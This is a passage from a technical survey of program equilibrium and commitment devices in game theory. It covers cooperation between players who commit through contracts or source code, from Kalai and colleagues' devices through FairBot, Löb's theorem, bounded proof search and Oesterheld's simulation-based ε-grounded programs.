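| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alone, cooperative** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alone, aggressive** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other spouse hires a flexible lawyer, hiring another flexible lawyer gives 2, hiring a tough one gives 1, and acting alone gives 0 or 1. Against each of the other spouse's three remaining choices, a flexible lawyer does as well as anything else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning it never does worse than another choice and sometimes does better. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, and if one spouse dismisses theirs, the other's lawyer switches from cooperative to aggressive.

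Mutual aggression also remains an equilibrium. If each spouse is aggressive, whether through a tough lawyer or alone, neither can get more than 1 by changing strategy. But a spouse who switches to a flexible lawyer loses nothing, and gains if the other spouse does the same.

### What makes a commitment voluntary

Cooperation would be trivial if players could choose only cooperative devices. Kalai and colleagues therefore require the device space to be *voluntary*, so that each player can still play the original game without committing. For every action, a player must have a neutral device that plays that action whatever device the other player chooses. Each of the other player's devices must also respond identically to all these neutral devices, so an uncommitted player's action remains private.

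The table meets both conditions. A spouse who cooperates without a lawyer does so against every opponent, and the flexible lawyer is aggressive towards both kinds of unrepresented spouse. Without the privacy condition, a device could wait to see what an uncommitted player did. That would amount to moving second, which Harris and Taylor had objected to in metagames.

Privacy also guarantees each player at least the minimax value in any equilibrium. However the other player chooses among devices, those devices respond to an uncommitted player with the same probabilities over actions, whichever action the uncommitted player takes. That player can choose a best response to these probabilities, which by definition gives at least the minimax value.

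Players must be able to observe each other's commitment devices, or the devices must at least be able to respond to each other. Kalai and colleagues note that economists have disagreed about what happens otherwise. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hiring an agent whom the other side cannot observe would not really change a game's equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could still change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues also left open which of their devices would be natural in real life, which they said would need a different kind of analysis.

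### A lottery that neither player controls

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case because one cell of its table is good for both players. The 2007 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives an example with no such cell, in which two firms decide whether to enter a market.

| | Column enters | Column stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Row stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Entering is dominant, so both firms enter and get 1. They would prefer that only one entered, but the firm that stayed out would get nothing. In a repeated game they could take turns and average 5 each. If they play only once, they need to choose at random which firm enters.

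It is not enough for each to randomise separately. If both firms enter with probability *p*, each expects

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 10 = 10*p* − 9*p*².

This is highest when *p* = 5/9, which gives each firm 2 7/9. Both firms then enter about 31 percent of the time and both stay out about 20 percent. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately, so the highest equal payoff it covers is 2 7/9 for each firm.

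Kalai and colleagues reach 5 with a *jointly controlled lottery*. A simplified version of their device contains a plan, a number *r* between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. Here, the plan is to let Row enter alone if the lottery number is below 1/2 and to let Column enter alone otherwise. If both devices contain the same plan, the lottery number is the fractional part of *r*₁ + *r*₂. For example, if Row picks 0.7 and Column picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3, so the lottery number is 0.3 and Row enters. If the plans differ, or either player hasn't committed, both devices play their fallback actions.

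In equilibrium, each firm chooses this plan, draws its number at random and makes "enter" its fallback. Each firm's expected payoff is then (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Column cannot gain by picking a favourable number, because if Row's number is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the lottery number is too, whatever Column adds to it. If Column names a different plan or refuses to commit, Row enters and Column gets at most 1.

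The same construction proves the *commitment folk theorem*. Every finite two-player game has a single voluntary device space whose equilibria yield every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least their minimax value. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one covers payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

The theorem also depends on limits to what devices can read. In one of the paper's examples, a trendsetter wants to dress differently from a copier, who wants to dress alike. Each has two styles, and whoever succeeds gets 3 while the other gets 1. Either can also give up, which leaves the other with 10. To hold a deviator to the minimax value of 2, the punisher must choose each style with probability 1/2, since the deviator could exploit a predictable style to get 3. These devices cannot randomise, so the punisher picks the fallback style at random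 before choosing the device. If the deviator's device could read that fallback, the deviator could still get 3, so the paper excludes such devices from its space.

A trusted mediator who could only make recommendations would not help the two firms. A firm told to stay out would do better to enter, and the other firm would act as before. A commitment device, by contrast, changes its action when the other player deviates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people could create the same lottery by contract. Each party would submit a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope, and the contract would give the prize to one party if the numbers matched and to the other if they did not. Instead of using an envelope, each party could publish the product of either two or three large primes. Nobody else could feasibly count the factors until that party revealed them.

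### When thinking has a cost

Tennenholtz kept his programs from running forever by forbidding loops. Fortnow allowed any program but discounted payoffs by running time in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008). A player whose program takes *t* steps receives the base-game payoff multiplied by *δ*ᵗ, where *δ* is slightly below 1, and a player whose program never stops receives nothing. Fortnow suggested a *δ* of about 1 − 10⁻¹². In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that compares texts before cooperating could then take about 690 billion steps before it would be better to defect immediately.

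Besides detecting an unfamiliar text, these programs can simulate it, find out which action it is about to take and choose the most damaging reply. In the example of the trendsetter and the copier, a punisher who knows the deviator's style can hold the deviator to a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Fortnow's folk theorem therefore includes some payoffs that are too low for the earlier folk theorems, although it reaches each target only approximately. If the deviator's program simulates the punisher in return, it may never stop, in which case it gets 0.

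Reducing payoffs for computation time also eliminates some equilibria. In one of Fortnow's examples, player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by moving up, and no outcome gives player 1 more. The players might aim for an average payoff of 1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, but player 1's program would then have to do some work, such as reading the other program. Player 1 would do slightly better by moving up at once. The theorem therefore requires that each player can get more than the punishment payoff in some outcome.

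Fortnow also found a program equilibrium for a game in which two players each name an integer. The player with the larger number wins $100, and they split the money if the numbers are equal. The ordinary game has no Nash equilibrium because any number loses to a larger one. In the program equilibrium, both players submit a program that names 1 if the other program's text matches its own. Otherwise it simulates the other program and names a number one higher. Both players get almost $50, and a player who switches to a different program gets nothing.

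### Contracts that refer to contracts

In the models so far, either the theorist has had to supply suitable devices or the players have had to supply a suitable text. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, criticised models that start with ordinary contracts and then add the special one needed for cooperation. They preferred to fix a language and let players write any contract in it.

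Their motivating example is tax law. Pennsylvania exempts some residents of other states from its taxes if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A state that offered the exemption unconditionally would give Pennsylvania no reason to exempt anyone in return. A reciprocal law should therefore exempt the residents of any state with a reciprocal law, but this definition is circular.

Peters and Szentes remove the circularity with Gödel numbers. Suppose that each contract has its own number, and consider a template with a blank, *x*:

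*Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text produced by writing* x *in the blank of template number* x. *Otherwise, defect.*

The template has a number, say 5,000. When 5,000 is written in its blank, the completed contract requires cooperation with the text produced by writing 5,000 in the blank of template 5,000, which is the completed contract itself. If both players sign it, both cooperate. Any other contract has a different number and leads to defection. Like J. V. Howard's program, the contract describes how to construct its own text instead of containing a full copy.

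Peters and Szentes's contract language can express any function that a formula of arithmetic can define, including functions that no computer program can calculate. Such a formula has a definite value even where a program might run forever. A contract can also require cooperation with every contract that has the same meaning, even if the text is spaced differently. But Fortnow notes that this is equivalent to giving the players answers to questions that no program can settle, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A court might be unable to work out what such a contract required. Ordinary programs can compute the particular contracts that Peters and Szentes use to support cooperation, so those contracts avoid this problem.

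Fixing the language allowed Peters and Szentes to prove which outcomes are impossible as well as which are possible. They pointed out that Tennenholtz's theorem had not ruled out equilibria in which some players get less than their minimax value. In their model, a player can always write a contract that leaves every action open. When the players know each other's payoffs and do not randomise, contracts can support an outcome if and only if it gives every player at least the minimax value. The version published in 2012 shows that when players have private information, contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

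### Secrets

Private information can make commitment devices useful even to players with the same goal. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability. One player lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at home. They cannot talk, and must both go to the right place to dig it up. Without commitment devices, they can succeed at most two times in three.

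Now each player has two devices to choose from. The stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other player's device is stubborn, and to the third place if that device is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise. They always find the treasure, because the flexible device responds to the other player's choice of device, which reveals whether the treasure is at that player's home.

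Sharing information with an adversary is harder. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. Only Country 2 knows whether its military is strong or weak. It also has a weak point in one of two locations, and inspectors who verified its strength would also discover which one.

This can lead to war. Suppose, for example, that country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, that the territory is worth 1, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either type would accept, or 0.2, which only the weak type would accept. Country 1 does better on average with the lower offer if the probability that country 2 is strong is below 2/3. But a strong country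 2 rejects that offer and they fight, with expected payoffs of 0.6 for country 2 and 0.2 for country 1, which together are 0.2 less than the territory is worth.

If a strong country 2 admitted the inspectors, country 1 would offer 0.6. But country 1 would also learn where country 2's weak point is and could attack it, so country 2 would end up worse off than after a war. Country 2 therefore keeps its strength secret.

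DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that reveal information conditionally. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is committed to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 2 is strong, it gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3. If it is weak, the shares are reversed. Either way, each country gets 0.1 more than it would from war. If country 1 submits a different device, it learns nothing and faces war. A weak country 2 would like to pass for strong, but the inspection prevents this.

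Their folk theorem generalises the example. The devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever their private information, at least as much as they could get while being punished. The punishers share information among themselves but hide it from the deviator. In an earlier model by Françoise Forges, players could not verify one another's information, so an equilibrium also had to give them no reason to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton observe that the contracts of Peters and Szentes support fewer outcomes because they reveal information unconditionally, which a deviator can exploit.

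Conditional revelation isn't always necessary. If country 2 had no weak point, or could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, a strong country 2 would offer the proof, and country 1 would infer that a country which refused was weak. The new devices matter when one fact cannot be verified without exposing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could face this problem if they had to share their source code to prove something about themselves. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a related practical objection to conditional commitments in general, that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their commitment strategies or code.

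The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem still recognise only one exact set of partners. DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that evaluates the other programs by simulating them. With a small probability, it reveals its information and cooperates unconditionally, which keeps the simulations from running forever but lets a deviating player exploit it slightly.

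## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will (2013–2026)

A program that checks whether its opponent's text matches its own rejects a partner over an extra space, and a program that simulates its opponent may never finish. A program can instead try to prove from its opponent's source code that the opponent will cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two such programs cooperate with each other. At a workshop in Berkeley, California, in April 2013, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed a theory around this result, which they presented in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

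Their simplest program, FairBot, has one rule:

*If there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The proof must use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, called Gödel numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA itself can prove. FairBot accepts proofs of any length, so it is an idealisation that no computer could run.

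FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because this is easy to prove. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because a reliable theory cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this result is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to go first, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, as they did for two players who each "do whatever the other does". In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a limit on proof length would do. These also cooperate, but everyone asked at first either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

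### Löb's theorem

The result depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*φ* stand for "PA has a proof of *φ*", and let PA ⊢ *φ* mean that PA proves *φ*. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*, then PA ⊢ *φ*.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if *φ* has a proof in PA, then *φ* is true", then PA can prove *φ* itself. PA can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it already proves. For example, if PA could prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, it would also prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, then 0 = 1", and so, by the theorem, 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

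Now let *A* be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and *B* the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. This is how the programs work, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*), from line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
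4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 2 and 3.
5. *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and both do. Neither has to go first, because the proof depends only on their source code and exists before either acts.

Most of the people Critch asked imagined an endless regress, in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves something. Löb's argument avoids this by using a sentence that refers to itself, much as J. V. Howard's program refers to itself. Let *E* be the statement that both programs cooperate. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then *E*". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then PA proves "if Ψ has a proof, then *E*". PA can also check the proof of Ψ, so it proves that Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof of *E*. A proof of *E* makes the programs cooperate, so *E*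 is true. We have shown that if Ψ has a proof, then *E* is true. This is equivalent to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ, and *E* follows.

Critch later published a shorter proof of cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), using a lemma by James Payor: if PA ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA ⊢ *x*. Any *x* implies "□*x* → *x*", so □*x* implies □(□*x* → *x*), which by assumption implies *x*. PA therefore proves □*x* → *x*, so it also proves □(□*x* → *x*) and hence *x*. This takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

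The lemma works well for groups. Each member cooperates if it can prove the statement "if every member can prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates." Payor still disliked Löb's method as a model of how agents choose, and preferred agents that cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it.

### Different code and unreliable proofs

Only the first line of the derivation concerns the programs' code, so two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages, Gödel numberings or formal theories. It is enough for the theories to share a part in which the derivation works. Barasz and colleagues pair a FairBot whose theory includes the axiom "PA is consistent" with one whose theory includes "PA is inconsistent", and the two still cooperate.

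FairBot is also *unexploitable*, which means it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will, and if its theory is *sound*, everything the theory proves is true. An opponent that provably cooperates therefore gets 2 from FairBot, and any other opponent gets at most 1. Since two FairBots get 2 each, neither player gains by submitting a different program, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

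FairBot loses this protection if its theory is unsound. For example, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. Suppose FairBot uses this theory against a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The theory proves that the program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates, but the program defects and gets 3.

### PrudentBot and the stronger theory

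FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it would earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, and argue that much in the world acts like an unconditional cooperator without deserving anything in return. In their facetious example, a cold virus could mutate to make its host much sicker but does not, yet nobody would repay it by infecting friends.

They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with everyone.

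PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to verify that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA could prove that no such proof exists only by proving its own consistency. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects.

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards a finite list of simpler modal agents. For example, "FairBot cooperates with *X*" is equivalent to □("*X* cooperates with FairBot"). A finite calculation can determine the outcome of any match between two modal agents, even though their proofs have no length limit. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that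 performs this calculation.

The calculation works in levels, numbered from 0. A statement □*φ* counts as true at a level if *φ* is true at every lower level. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so everything counts as provable, as it would if PA were inconsistent. Each program's action eventually stops changing from one level to the next, and that final action is the one the program actually takes. In this table, C means the first program cooperates and D means it defects.

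| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D |

A statement is provable in PA if it holds at every level, and in PA+1 if it holds from level 1 upwards. FairBot defects against DefectBot only from level 1 upwards, so PA+1 can prove that it defects but PA cannot. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and copies of itself.

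PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that checks only how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If FairBot provably cooperates with such an agent, the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. A program that compares texts is not a modal agent, because it may treat two programs differently even if they always act alike.

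No program does best against every opponent. For any program *X*, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except *X*. Restricting the field to modal agents does not solve this, since one of them, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot.

### Limits on proof length

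A real program must stop searching at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied two programs that look for proofs of at most *k* characters:

- DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It is FairBot with a limit.
- CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates.

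The limit matters even against simple opponents. With *k* = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof of DefectBot's behaviour is that short. With *k* equal to a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

If the proof system is sound, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. Although this makes CupodBot look more generous, two CupodBots defect against each other and two DupocBots cooperate when *k* is large enough. Each program finds a proof of the outcome it is searching for, because finding the proof would bring that outcome about. The regress argument suggests instead that two copies of either program would find no proof and fall back on their defaults, so CupodBots would cooperate and DupocBots would defect. When Critch and colleagues put the DupocBot case to about 100 computer science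 graduate students and faculty, about 95 percent predicted defection.

Critch had proved the version of Löb's theorem that this requires. Let *S* be the proof system, let □ₖ*φ* mean that *φ* has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In the form needed here:

If *S* ⊢ "for every *k*, □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*)", then *S* ⊢ "for every *k* above some threshold, *p*(*k*)".

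For DupocBot, *p*(*k*) is the statement "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing down that number. Even a billion takes only 30 binary digits. The proof therefore fits within the limit once *k* is large enough. The theorem does not give the threshold.

Critch proved that two programs with different code and different proof-search limits cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that both limits are high enough and grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. Programs can also cooperate without being certain of each other's actions. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When *q* is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate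 at least 80 percent of the time.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what DupocBot does against CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. An argument by symmetry fails even though the programs are mirror images, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved the problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They added to PA a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof, which they call *transposition*, produces another valid proof of the same length.

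DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". Transposition swaps DupocBot and CupodBot, so it turns this statement into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which CupodBot tries to prove. With equal limits, the two searches must then both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But then DupocBot would have proved a false statement, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail for every *k*, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

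With the outcomes against copies, this gives the payoffs for large *k*:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the roles reversed. DupocBot is the dominant choice, and two players who both choose it get the good outcome. The proof depends on the system being symmetrical, so it would not directly apply to a system that fixed cooperation as 0 and defection as 1.

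Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the earlier paper. That paper describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and states that the program cooperates with CooperateBot. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Finding a proof would make the program defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof and defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. This also settles a second open problem, because DupocBot defects against this program too.

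### What the Lean version leaves open

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements, and AI models from Anthropic wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. People still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions describe the intended programs and proof system. About 96,000 lines prove that the system can check its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger form of this property.

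The Lean version covers 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. It settles the outcome of 69, and for the other nine it proves which outcome follows from each answer to a question about proof length.

It is not known whether DupocBot cooperates with a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. That program cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search for such a proof fails. DupocBot must prove that the search fails within *k* symbols, which is also the search's limit. If it can, both cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3. A proof that short would imply that the proof system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of up to *n* symbols reaches a contradiction. Logicians know that proving this takes at least *n*^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0, but not whether about *n* symbols are enough.

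This is the finite form of the problem that PrudentBot solved by using PA+1. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses the same limit for both tests, but its cooperation with its own copy or with DupocBot again depends on proofs of failed searches fitting within the limit. If they do not fit, it defects against both and loses much of PrudentBot's appeal.

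Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs spread. The payoff was 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. When they assumed that proofs of failed searches do not fit, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 percent reached full cooperation. Adding two programs, one that defects only against DupocBot and one that defects only against CupodBot, lowered the share under the first assumption from 100 to 97.5 percent.

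### Finding proofs about real agents

The simplest search tries every text in alphabetical order. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters, so nobody could run DupocBot this way. Duclaux and colleagues used proofs, rather than test runs, to establish what their programs do.

Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search does not affect their theorem. If both programs first check the proof that they will cooperate, they can finish in a fraction of a second. Programmers could supply this proof in advance, but it would have to match the details of both programs, which would leave less freedom in how to write them. Another of the ten open problems was whether two DupocBots could find the proof themselves on an ordinary computer. If the search fails, two DupocBots defect and get 1 each, while in Chicken, two programs that swerve only after proving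 that the other will swerve would crash and get 0.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* is optimistic about existing tools for analysing software. Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, traces the possible paths through a program without its source code. But it does this to find security flaws, which is easier than proving what an agent will choose when that choice depends on proofs about another agent.

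Barasz and colleagues noted that their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that even the finite versions might need impossibly long computations. They thought governments and corporations resembled their programs more than individual people do, but did not consider the application straightforward.

Critch and colleagues also draft a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that have inspected each other's rules, staff and culture. If each will cooperate once it knows that the other will, a signed statement that both will cooperate can be self-fulfilling, even without enforcement. They also warn that greater openness could lead two institutions to start defecting if they had cooperated only because neither understood the other well enough to predict defection. Unlike the theorems, this advice assumes that an institution follows its rules as reliably as a program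 follows its code.

Proving something about an AI system doesn't require predicting everything the system does. The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses only the fact that each cooperates if there is a proof that the other will. A programmer could put this rule in a short, checkable program that controls the final action of a much more complicated system. Establishing the same fact about a neural network that makes the decision itself would be far harder. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and such networks, and suggest that research on models' internal computations might help close it.

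## Programs that simulate one another, and the link to repeated games (2018–2025)

A program can run a neural network even if it cannot prove anything about the network. Suppose a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma runs its opponent's code to compute how the opponent would play against it, then copies that action. This works against an opponent that chooses without simulating anyone, but two copies of the program would run each other forever.

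Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with one extra instruction:

*With probability* ε*, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

Here ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.01. The program is called the *ε-grounded FairBot*. When it meets its copy, each program usually runs the other, but every run has probability ε of ending the chain. The chain is still going after *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so it ends with probability 1. It takes exactly *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, and on average it takes

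ε + 2(1 − ε)ε + 3(1 − ε)²ε + … = 1/ε

runs, or 100 when ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates without looking at its opponent. The program that ran it copies this action, and so does every program above, up to the real one. Two grounded programs therefore always cooperate, although each does so blindly only one time in a hundred. It is even enough for one of them to have an ε above 0.

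The program responds only to what its opponent does, so an extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference.

### The same threshold as in repeated play

An unconditional defector gets 3 from the grounded program with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Submitting the grounded program gives 2, which is at least as much when ε ≤ 1/2.

A deviating program could also defect only some of the time. With the standard payoffs, a player gets 2 points if the other cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. If a program defects against the grounded program with probability *q*, the grounded program defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. The deviator's expected payoff is then

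*q* + 2[1 − (1 − ε)*q*] = 2 − (1 − 2ε)*q*.

This is at most 2 when ε ≤ 1/2. The calculation applies to every opponent that halts, so two grounded programs form a program equilibrium.

In the repeated game, a player considering defection compared 2 with 3(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, where *δ* was the weight on the next round. Replacing *δ* with 1 − ε turns the second payoff into 1 + 2ε and the condition *δ* ≥ 1/2 into ε ≤ 1/2. A defector in the repeated game profits during the one round before the other player reacts. A program that compares texts leaves no such round, so a deviator gets only 1 against it. The grounded program brings the round back with weight ε, because it needs a positive ε for the simulations to end. When ε is 0.01, a defector gets 1.02.

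### Turning repeated-game policies into programs

The grounded program is a version of tit for tat. It starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's action from the previous round, although the earlier rounds take place only in simulation. Oesterheld generalised this to other two-player games. Any policy for the repeated game that specifies a first action and a response to the other player's last action can be turned into a program. The program plays the first action with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and responds to the simulated action.

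The program inherits properties of the policy, including its *exploitability*, which is how much more an opponent can get than the player using it. In Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of tit for tat, which loses only the first round against a player who always defects. The grounded version of tit for tat gets 1 − ε and the defector gets 1 + 2ε, the same average payoffs as in the repeated game when *δ* is 1 − ε.

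Weaknesses carry over as well. In repeated Chicken, a driver facing tit for tat can go straight once and then swerve, for payoffs of 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 2. The point gained comes a round before the point lost, so tit for tat is not quite an equilibrium. In the program game, suppose a driver goes straight with probability *q* against a grounded program that copies. The driver's expected payoff is

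2 + ε*q* − 2(1 − ε)*q*²,

which is slightly above 2 when *q* is small. With ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.02, for example, it is about 2.001.

Players in the repeated game could prevent this by going straight forever after one offence. The grounded program cannot do so because it observes only one simulated action, which doesn't show whether there was an earlier offence. It also cannot use "win-stay, lose-switch", in which a player repeats its last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, because this requires the player's own last action as well as the opponent's.

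### Simulating more than one program

Why not run more simulations? Suppose there are three players and each program runs both of the others unless it acts blindly. Each simulation then usually starts two more. If *f* is the probability that the whole process ends, then

*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is *f* = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.1, the programs reach a decision only one time in nine.

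*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives every player 1 point and a defector keeps 2. Suppose each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates a random opponent and copies its action. Cooperation is then an equilibrium for ε ≤ 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defection punishes everyone.

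In another of their games, player 1 does need to simulate both of the other players to know whom to punish. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 of that player's points and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

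Cooper and colleagues make this possible by controlling when the simulations stop. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004. The third number is the first below ε, so the program treats the current game as round three. It simulates round one by running every program, including itself, on the list that starts at 0.004. The first number on that list is already below ε, so they all act without simulating. The program then simulates round two by running them all on the list that starts at 0.35, and finally chooses its action based on what happened in both rounds.

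Every simulation is therefore at an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process must end. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and running them all would usually make the average running time infinite, even though the programs always halt. Storing each result for reuse avoids this, and the average running time then grows only polynomially with 1/ε if the policies are quick to compute.

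If all the programs receive the same list, they simulate the same history, and chance decides only which round is real. Any policy for the repeated game can then become a program, including one that punishes permanently. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players, which includes payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In Chicken, both drivers can swerve and permanently punish any failure to swerve, as long as ε ≤ 1/2.

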